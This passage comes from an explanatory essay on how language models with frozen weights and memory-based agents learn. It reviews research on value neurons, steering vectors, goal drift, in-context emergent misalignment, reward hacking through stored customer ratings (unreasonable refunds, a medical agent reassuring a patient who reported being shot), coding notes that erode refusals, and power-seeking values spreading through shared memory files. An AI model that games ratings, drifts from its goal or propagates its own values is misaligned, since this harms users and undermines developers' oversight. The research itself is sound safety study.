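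If his critics are right, a model could master a new field through its own notes while its weights stayed the same. Rewards during training would have shaped how it learns, but its later learning would not need a reward. Developers could still put scores into its context, as Song and colleagues did, but the model would respond to them only as its earlier training had taught it to.

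## Neurons in language models that track expected success

A language model with frozen weights receives no reward unless someone puts a score in its context. Its activations could still contain a running estimate of how well its work is going, much as neurons in a trained mouse's striatum represent the value of what the mouse expects. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched several open models for such an estimate. They called the neurons they found "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain.

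For each token, every layer of a transformer passes on a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. Xu and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron, so these neurons are not cells or separate parts of the network.

### How a probe finds value neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small second network that takes the hidden state of one layer and outputs a single number. The language model stayed frozen while it solved maths problems. A checker marked each final answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the probe learned to predict that mark from the hidden states as the model worked. The probe's output estimates V, which here means the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from that point.

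The probe learned from TD errors. No reward arrives until the answer is finished, so before then the error is the change in the forecast from one token to the next. At the end, it is the checker's mark minus the last forecast. Training minimizes the squares of these errors, so that each forecast matches the next and the last forecast matches the mark.

Xu and colleagues then tested the probe at a difficult moment, after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. They measured the probe's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gave a higher forecast to a problem the model went on to solve than to one it went on to fail. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

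To see how many neurons the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe. They removed the lowest-ranked neurons in stages and measured AUC after each stage. AUC barely fell even with 99% of the neurons removed. The remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, are the value neurons. They found value neurons in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, on coding and instruction-following tasks as well as maths.

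The forecasts are only moderately accurate. Over four models and two tests, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for an earlier method that reads the whole hidden state and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it is. But question length alone scored 0.62, and on the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons in both tests. The 0.67 also comes from the best level of pruning, so it may be too high. At the end of a finished answer, AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the model can use its whole solution.

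### What happens when researchers silence them

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. So Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, in one layer at a time, and tested the altered model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model was a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights that normally solves 75.2% of them. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of neurons chosen at random, with a probe for predicting the next token, or with Wanda, an existing method for finding the important parts of a network.

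| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Next-token neurons silenced | Wanda's neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Silencing value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

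Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward, but the results more clearly support a weaker conclusion, that the model needs these neurons for reasoning. Silencing them could harm maths more than factual recall whatever they represent, because a factual answer takes a few words, while a maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, any of which can go wrong. If silencing gave each token a 1% chance of error, a two-token answer would be free of these errors 98% of the time, and a 200-token solution only 13% of the time.

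Xu and colleagues also name two confounds. Probes trained on different samples of the model's answers might pick out different neurons, and the value neurons may overlap with positions where activations are unusually large. Such overlap cannot easily explain the whole effect, since silencing the positions with the most extreme activations left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge an independent replication by Nell Watson but don't give its results.

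Value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Under the strictest pruning, the original shared about 44% of its value neurons with each version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Learning to predict text may be enough to produce these neurons, perhaps because a solution that is going well tends to continue differently from one that is going badly.

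### Dopamine neurons and the choice of reasoning steps

To find neurons that track the TD error, Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs. At each break, they had the model finish the problem several times and counted how often it succeeded. If two of eight attempts succeed starting before a paragraph, and six of eight succeed starting after it, the estimated value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the paragraph has a TD error of about +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden states, and used the same pruning method to identify the dopamine neurons.

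One of these neurons, number 1517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. It dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. Silencing 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers shifted these peaks and dips, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons mostly left them in place.

The overall correlations are weaker than these examples suggest. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with a TD error above 0.3 or below −0.3, which excludes steps that changed the odds only slightly. Even on these large errors, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.281 across layers, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.152 with a cut-off of 0.1. The best layers must do better than the average, but the signal seems to detect breakthroughs and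 blunders better than it tracks gradual progress.

The probe still improved accuracy when it was used to guide the models' solutions. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random and 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of whether each candidate was correct. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on GSM8K, where Llama solved 94.4% of problems with it and 90.7% with random choice.

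In these experiments, an outside program read the signal and made the choice. Xu and colleagues do not show that the language model learns from its "dopamine neurons" as a brain learns from dopamine, and they say the name is an analogy that does not establish a biological correspondence.

### TD errors in Llama

Earlier research had found a signal of this kind in a model that was learning from rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play 30 rounds of a simple game. In each round, the model chose left or right, which led to one of two states but earned no reward, and then chose again and received points. The prompt contained the record of earlier rounds and an instruction to maximise reward. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best strategy. A smaller version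 with 8 billion weights did not improve.

Llama's choices resembled those of Q-learning, a TD method that keeps a separate value for each action in each situation. To look for the matching error signal, Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, in layer 34 of 80, correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of a Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices. When they switched it off, Llama played worse and less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with TD error did not make Llama's play less like Q-learning.

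This signal therefore helps the model learn from rewards in its prompt, but a further experiment makes it harder to call it a reward signal. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards, and asked it to predict the next point. They again found features that matched TD errors, but these were errors in forecasting which points would come up later. TD learning can forecast any quantity that arrives over time. Llama seems to have a general way of forecasting that it applies to rewards when the prompt contains them, whereas an animal's inborn reward detectors don't need a prompt.

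### Emotion and preference vectors

Predicting success is different from wanting it, and several studies in 2026 looked for internal signals that affect what a model chooses. They relied on steering, which means adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's hidden state while it runs.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and made a vector for each emotion from the model's average activations on those stories. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to increase its chance of being chosen over an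 equally rated activity from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. Steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat on tasks.

Finding such a vector proves little by itself. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple averages of word vectors, which ignore context, are enough to identify the emotion in a text even when the text never names it. This objection applies to reading emotions from a model's activations, but it does not explain why adding the vectors changes the model's choices.

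Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that Claude's vectors affect its behaviour but doubt that they work as emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas Goldenberg and Gross see the vectors as learned concepts that influence Claude's words like any other part of the context. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree, because they found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a fictional character.

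In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured which tasks two models preferred and trained a probe to predict those preferences, instead of starting from emotion words. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the probe's vector to one task in a pair and subtracting it from the other could move the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

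A few words in the prompt could change how tasks scored on this vector. With no special instructions, the probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but it scored them higher when the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. Telling a model that it loved cheese raised the scores of tasks about cheese. The vector seems to represent what is good for whichever character the model is playing, rather than a fixed set of likes.

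### Hidden states that change later choices

Reward influences an animal's current choice. It also makes the animal return later to a place where something good happened. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested for a similar effect in seven open models with frozen weights.

Each model wrote short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then ran the text through the model again and, during the passages about one zone, steered it with a vector made from descriptions of good and bad experiences. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition, and the only difference was in the cache, the stored results from earlier tokens that a model uses to process later ones.

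In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model favour the zone and negative steering made it favour the other one, with stronger effects at higher doses. Random vectors had much smaller effects. This partly answers Goldenberg and Gross, since the steering left a trace that affected choices after the steering ended. But the weights do not change, so the trace disappears with the cache.

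Berg and Kaiser also traced when one model, OLMo-2-32B, acquired this behaviour. The effect was almost absent after the model had learned to predict text. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage that uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. The vector hardly changed between these stages, so the later training seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices.

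*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a similar result after training models on mazes with emotionally neutral symbols. A vector taken from punished moves made models refuse, backtrack and express uncertainty in unrelated tasks, while a vector from rewarded moves had the opposite effects. Both vectors also had these effects in models that had never trained on the mazes. The effects largely persisted when ordinary training on examples replaced reinforcement learning, so they are not specific to learning from rewards.

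It is less clear whose good or bad state these vectors represent, but they seem to mark a zone as good or bad for anyone. When Berg and Kaiser's text described visits by a person called Maya, steering those passages changed the model's own choice about as much as before. The model also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would share the preference.

In a final experiment, OLMo could use a tool to switch off steering that the researchers had imposed. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4–5% under positive steering. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than a model with no steering imposed. The model appeared to be avoiding something unpleasant, though the negative text it wrote under steering may have prompted it to use the tool. A replication titled *Steering, not relief-seeking* raises a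 similar doubt about *The Pain Axis* (2026), which gave steered models a button for relief.

### Whether these signals are a counterpart to innate reward

There is a reasonable case for calling these signals a counterpart to innate reward circuitry. Models compute them from what has happened so far, and changing them changes behaviour. Some resemble the TD errors that dopamine carries. Berg and Kaiser's experiment resembles conditioning experiments in which an animal comes to prefer a place because of what it experienced there.

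But value neurons resemble V in the TD formula and dopamine neurons resemble δ, while innate reward supplies r. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, r came from the checker, which sent its marks to the probe and never to the language model. Berg and Kaiser's vector acts most like r, but the researchers had to inject it, just as a laser supplied the reward in the experiments on mice. In ordinary use, a model would produce such a signal only by interpreting its text as training had taught it to.

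The signals therefore have no sensor of their own, which is the clearest difference from innate reward. A model working alone can expect success, as the person in Byrnes's example expects a sweater to feel good, but it has no equivalent of putting the sweater on. A test result or a user's complaint can change its estimate, but the model has to interpret that text too.

The signals also don't cause lasting change, because they don't alter the model's weights. They fit the other two properties of innate reward only partly. Frozen weights fix how the model computes the signals, but a change of persona can reverse which tasks score as good. By contrast, hunger makes food more rewarding to a mouse but doesn't make injury attractive. The model cannot rewrite its own weights to change the signals, but it can influence them through the text it writes, as a user can through the prompt.

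"Estimate of success" describes value neurons better than "reward" does, and it leaves open what counts as success. Success meant a correct answer for Xu and colleagues' probe and the points in the prompt for Llama, while for Gemma it depended on the persona. Xu and colleagues suggest that their probes could guide further training. Such training would give the estimates a lasting effect on the weights, but if developers trained a model only on them and stopped checking its answers, it could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

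## Agents that learn only by adding text to their context and memory files

A language model with frozen weights can keep what it learns only as text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Samuel Knoche, 2026) compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new memories and so relies on a notebook. Many AI agents now work this way, and nothing in the basic design scores the text they save.

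### How a lesson gets from one session to the next

Some coding agents run on software that copies a file of project notes into the context window at the start of every session, whether or not the notes helped last time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file called CLAUDE.md, and some others use one called AGENTS.md. The developer may have written some of the notes, and the agent may have added others.

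Agents also have notes that the software doesn't load automatically. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, such as publishing a new version of the shop. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions if it judges the skill relevant. A memory bank can hold thousands of records of earlier work, and a search program retrieves the few that most resemble the current task. A useful lesson that the search misses has no effect on that task.

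The agent edits the code and runs the project's tests. Its weights determine each action, given the notes and the request. Forty tests fail with a message that the database is not running. This message comes from a program outside the learned model, but it reaches the agent only as text, which the agent interprets according to its training.

Suppose an agent's tests fail until it starts the database, and it then adds a line to its notes. It could write "Start the database before running the tests", "Skip the tests that need the database" or "Ignore test failures in this project". Any of these would get it past the same error next time, though only the first is a good lesson. The agent receives no score for any of them. It writes whichever one its training makes most likely, given any instructions it has about taking notes. It makes similar choices on a larger scale during compaction, when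 its context window is nearly full and it replaces the record of hours of work with a summary a few thousand tokens long.

In the next session the software loads the new line, and the weights determine how the agent applies it. It may start the database and move on, or it may start databases in projects that don't need one. The whole loop fits in two lines:

a ~ p_w(a | m, x)

m′ ~ p_w(m′ | m, x, a, o)

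Here m is the memory, x is the request, a is what the agent does, o is the outcome, m′ is the updated memory and w is the weights. The symbol ~ means the model samples from the probabilities on the right. Both lines use the same w, and nothing in the loop changes it.

The memory m has the same role as the activations h in the RL² network, except that it consists of words and outlasts the session. Developers can also train an agent to take useful notes. Knoche describes Context-Folding, a method that trains an agent to replace the steps of a finished subtask with a short summary, so that it needs only about a tenth of the active context. The reward used in this training shapes the agent's habits before release, but the agent receives no reward when it writes a particular note about the shop.

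When an agent learns only by adding text to its context and memory files, its trained judgement takes the place of innate reward. The weights behind that judgement are fixed, but the agent's judgements of what is good also depend on the text in its context, including its own earlier notes. A few poor notes could therefore affect how it judges the next one.

### Changes of belief after debate and reading

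Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after an activity, keeping the text of the activity in context. In some trials, a model debated another model about moral dilemmas and possibly harmful requests, or the other model tried to change its mind over ten rounds. In other trials, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched political and historical figures on the web, and then answered questions about policies such as gun control. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

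| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The large numbers for debate and persuasion are hard to interpret because changing position in an argument is not always a fault. Claude often refused the risky requests, which could persuade the other model that the requests were harmful, so some of these changes may have been towards caution.

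The effect of reading seems more worrying, since nobody was trying to persuade the model. Models generally moved towards the politics of what they had read. They moved further after reading conservative texts, probably because most of their initial answers were progressive and had more room to shift to the right.

Web research changed the fewest stated opinions, and GPT-5's 1.7% change may only be normal variation between answers. Geng and colleagues note that research agents keep short excerpts and summaries, not whole books. An agent that stores brief notes may therefore drift less than one that stores everything it reads.

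Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a position. After web research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of these choices, a much larger share than of its stated opinions. During persuasion, stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation continued. A developer who checks an agent only by asking for its opinions could miss changes in its actions.

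### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Agents usually receive their goals as text too, in a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep such a goal when later text favours a different one. Four models each managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Emails from investors and news stories then favoured the other goal but did not order the agent to change.

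Drift was the fall in the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything but its goal, greatly reduced drift in every model.

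In a harder test, the agent first pursued the opposite goal as a temporary step, then had to switch back by itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had filled more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few of the old stocks.

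Distance from the original instruction does not seem to cause most of the drift by itself. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text. Drift rose, especially in the models that had drifted before, which suggests that agents copy what they appear to have been doing. But an agent that copies nonsense fails to trade at all, whatever its goal, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

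In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models and found almost no drift. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

The same models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model a 30-round transcript in which GPT-4o mini had abandoned the profit goal, then had the model run the next ten rounds. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the correct goal but often didn't pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered every time, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer transcript that included a change of goal.

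Some of this drift looks more like carelessness than a new goal, since many models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the old ones. Results also differed in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first and later messages urged it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered from a bad transcript there, with Qwen the main exception. Drifting in this test meant treating the sickest patients sooner, so a low drift score shows that a model follows its system prompt, not that it has good values.

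The kind of text seems to affect the behavior of agents with memory more than the amount. Current models can ignore a long series of emails urging them to change course, but many follow a record of an agent that has already changed course. Memory files contain many such records.

### Misalignment from a few examples

Bad examples in the context can also affect unrelated behaviour. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, when models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, went on to behave badly in general. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can have the same effect while the weights stay frozen, and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context.

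Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested when harmful advice in a model's context leads it to give misaligned answers to other questions. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in the context, either as the assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents. They then asked 64 other questions, and a second model judged whether the replies were misaligned.

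Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often when reckless advice appeared as its own earlier answers. For example, it told a lonely person who had moved abroad to cut off their existing social support. When the same advice appeared in documents, fewer than 1% of its replies were misaligned. The difference remained on 35 questions unrelated to money or danger. On these, reckless financial answers led to misaligned replies 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% when the same text appeared in documents.

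The rate of misaligned replies depended on whether the context presented the advice as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue in the same style, the rate rose from 0% to 68% for documents containing reckless financial advice. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned replies.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the effect of financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often.

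Some models responded differently depending on where the text appeared to come from. When instructed to continue, Grok gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared as its own past answers, and less than 2% if it appeared as tool output. Gemini followed the text in both cases. In four tests of 105 replies each, a system message that labelled the material as untrusted evidence cut Gemini's rate of misaligned replies to zero, from 40% to 56% without the label. Developers can apply this to memory design by presenting old transcripts as records to consult rather than a pattern to continue. Liu and colleagues did not test the label against attackers who adapt to it.

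### Agents that pursue scores in their context

Some of the text that agents accumulate includes scores, such as customer ratings. These scores make reward hacking possible even when an agent's weights are frozen. Reward hacking means getting a high reward, or avoiding a low one, in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 play both an author and a judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author revised it, and they repeated this five times. The judge's scores rose and stayed high. People who scored the drafts by the same criteria saw little lasting improvement except in grammar and punctuation, and they gave the last draft a lower score than the one before it.

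A second copy of the judge, which was given only one draft at a time, produced scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the conversation that the author and judge shared. When the two received different amounts of that conversation, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. The problem was smaller with GPT-4, and human readers also preferred its later drafts. Pan and colleagues mention a related result from another team, in which a model that repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic.

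In these experiments the problem ended with the conversation, but memory can carry it into later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored each conversation along with the customer's rating, and tested it on ten new requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds bring good ratings.

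Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases by hand, because ten requests are a small sample. The cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each one, the memory contained past actions with feedback that made a bad shortcut look successful. In one case, the memory showed a medical agent getting good feedback for calming patients. When a new patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises. The seven models tested took the harmful shortcut in 72% of cases on average, with GPT-5 doing so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. None of the models took it without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to mislead, so the 72% figure measures how readily models follow bad lessons, not how often agents learn them.

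The ratings, like the scores in Song and colleagues' prompts, affected the model only because training had made it tend to repeat what appeared to work. In this case, that tendency outweighed its knowledge of gunshot wounds.

Memories that contain no scores can also weaken a model's safety training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and write down general strategies. With these strategies in its context, the model refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies were about fixing ordinary bugs. They may have led the model to treat every request as a problem to solve, or a long stretch of coding text may have had this effect whatever advice it contained.

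Instructing the models to treat memories as references and decide independently helped somewhat, raising the refusal rate to 66.9% and cutting the average rate of harmful shortcuts to 51.4%. These models date from 2025. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that newer models might resist better, but their tests did not include stored ratings.

### Stored rewards that steer a frozen model

A developer can also make stored rewards affect an agent's behavior directly, regardless of how the model interprets them. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a memory bank of past actions and their results. After each task, a language model reads the record and gives every step a reward. The system then stores each situation and action with a return, which is the sum of that step's reward and all later ones, with later rewards counting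 for less.

When the agent next faces a choice, the system retrieves the most similar past situations and calculates how much better or worse each action did than the average:

Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s)

Here V̂(s) is the average return in all the retrieved records, and Q̂(s, a) is the average in those where the agent took action a. The difference, Â, is the estimated advantage of the action. The system adds it to the score z that the model itself gives the action:

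z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + βÂ(s, a)

The number β sets how strongly the past counts. The model's chance of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the power of that action's score. Li and colleagues proved that this formula gives the best trade-off between raising the expected advantage and staying close to the original model's choices, and β sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an agent has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site, and it scores the "Catalog" menu 0.9 and the "Marketing" menu 0.7. It would choose Marketing 45% of the time. Suppose its memory also holds five similar visits, of which three went to Catalog and returned 0, and two went to Marketing and returned 1. The average return is 0.4, so Catalog has an advantage of −0.4 and Marketing has an advantage of +0.6. With β equal to 1, adding these advantages to the original scores gives 0.5 and 1.3,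 and the agent chooses Marketing 69% of the time. In a similar real case, Li and colleagues' system changed the scores from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.4 and 1.4.

An action with no record sometimes receives a small bonus so that the agent tries new actions. The bonus shrinks as the system finds more records of similar situations.

On its fifth attempt at the tasks in WebArena, which are set on realistic websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36% without memory, 43% with full transcripts of earlier attempts in its context, and 51% with Li and colleagues' method. Most of the benefit came from the information in the memory bank. On the administration site, the average success rate was 39% with no memory, 48% when the retrieved records appeared in the prompt, and 52% when they changed the scores directly.

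Reward therefore shapes learning again, even though the weights stay frozen. If payouts became fines, an agent built like Li and colleagues' would start to avoid them once enough records carried the new returns, whereas the bandit network trained with RL² would keep seeking them. A fixed rule turns the stored returns into a lasting change in behaviour, and in this respect they resemble innate reward more closely than ordinary notes do.

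Unlike innate reward, the reward r in these agents comes from an evaluator that is itself a language model judging a transcript, so any mistake the evaluator makes about which step deserved credit is stored directly in the memory bank. The method can make a rare action common, but it cannot add an action that the frozen model would never propose.

### What people can do with written memories

If an agent keeps what it learns in a notes file, its developers can read what a bad experience taught it, delete that one lesson, or restore last week's version, all within seconds. Nobody can do this with a person's brain. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks of learning after release are much smaller when updates are readable and limited in how far they can move the agent from the version its developers tested. People or monitoring software can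 check the file for worrying changes, and developers can remove the memories if the agent's behaviour has moved too far. They can also filter what the agent sees and what it keeps.

In Shao and colleagues' tests, the harmful shortcuts disappeared when the models had no memory, which suggests that resetting an agent's memory can remove them completely. A reset also erases the agent's good lessons, unless someone can identify the notes that caused the harm and delete only those.

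Harmful notes may be difficult to find even when every word is readable. A reviewer would probably have approved the coding strategies that halved Qwen's refusals. Geng and colleagues tested this more directly by masking the sentences most closely related to each political question before the model read a text. On a small selection of conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences masked, but masking reduced DeepSeek V3.1's figure from 16.7% to 6.7%. A filter that looks only for sentences about abortion or gun control could still miss much of what changes a model's views on them.

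An agent that can edit its notes can also influence its later behavior by saving conclusions that future sessions start from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers what happens when these conclusions concern the agent's own goals. An agent that should be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it may decide that one takes priority. Until recently, that reasoning was lost when the chat ended. An agent with memory can save the conclusion, and a later session may adopt it without repeating the argument or noticing the special case that prompted it.

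Some of these changes could be improvements, and developers may want them. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on those values and come to endorse them. The essay warns that nobody can predict where such reflection will lead. For example, a model that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness does not exist, and then have to decide what, if anything, to value instead.

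Shared memory can spread a conclusion beyond the agent that reached it. Several Claude Code agents working on one project may already read the same CLAUDE.md file, so a line that one of them writes can affect them all. The essay draws on an argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen about which values are likely to spread this way. Most values give an agent no reason to influence other agents' notes, but an agent that wants long-term influence has one, so its values are more likely to end up in shared memory. Mallen thinks most values of that kind are dangerous. The process is somewhat like natural selection, because the values that are copied most become common, whether or not they help with the work.

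Evidence for such spread is limited so far. The essay cites cases, documented by Adele Lopez, in which chatbots playing a mystical character persuaded users to post prompts that brought out the same character in other chats, so the spread depended on people. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, several models picked up a change of goal from another model's transcript, which is closer to direct spread between agents. But the experimenters passed the transcript on, and the first agent was not trying to influence the second.

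Written memories are also easy to steal or duplicate. To copy an agent that learns by changing its weights, someone has to obtain those weights, which companies guard. An agent that stores everything it has learned since release in a few files could copy them itself and start a new agent with the same notes. The essay still treats unreadable shared memory as the greater danger, because people can at least search text for signs of spread. To remove a line that has spread, they would have to find every file that contains it.

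## Models that update their own weights from prediction error or self-made rewards

Unlike agents that learn only by writing notes, some systems change some of their own weights while in use, without anyone judging how well they did. In some designs, developers choose a prediction error in advance, and the system learns from whatever it predicts badly. In others, the model produces its own learning signal. It may take a vote among its own answers, write its own training text, or learn to imitate the answer it would give if shown an expert's example.

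### Surprise as a learning signal in Titans

A transformer compares each token with the earlier ones in its context window, which takes a great deal of computation for long texts. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a second kind of memory to deal with this. A Titans model has an attention component for recent text, a set of fixed parameters for general knowledge of the task, and a long-term memory, which is a small neural network whose weights keep changing as the model processes text.

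The memory stores pairs. Two layers of the larger model turn each token into a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to output v when it receives k. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Here M is the memory network, and the right-hand side is the sum of squared differences between its output and the value. The model computes the gradient of this error and moves M's weights in the opposite direction. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when a token differs from what the memory already holds.

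The smallest possible memory is a single weight M that multiplies its input. Suppose M is 0.5, the input is 1 and the target is 2. The loss is (M − 2)², or 2.25, and the gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 2) = −3. With a step size of 0.1, M becomes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. If the target had been 0.6, the gradient would have been only −0.2, and M would have moved by 0.02. If the target had been 0.5, M would not have changed, just as the rat in the blocking experiment learned nothing from a fully predicted reward.

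The full update rule has two more features:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

S carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising moment. The number α controls how fast old contents fade, θ is the step size, and η controls how long surprise lasts. All three can vary from token to token. The outer loop trains the rest of the model, including the layers that produce keys and values, and the inner loop changes only the memory.

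This signal is innate in the sense that developers set it before the model is used. Like other prediction errors, though, it does not favour one outcome over another. If a shop's AI assistant reads two equally unexpected messages, one about a large order and one about a fraud, both cause equally large updates. Any tendency to seek orders and prevent fraud would have to come from the training of the rest of the model.

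The changes also don't last as long as changes in a brain. *Titans* describes weights that keep learning in use, but *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, notes that skills typically don't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. It therefore uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training".

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans models did better than transformers with the same context window and could handle more than 2 million tokens. Their language models were small, with at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the system, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

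### Memories that change at different speeds

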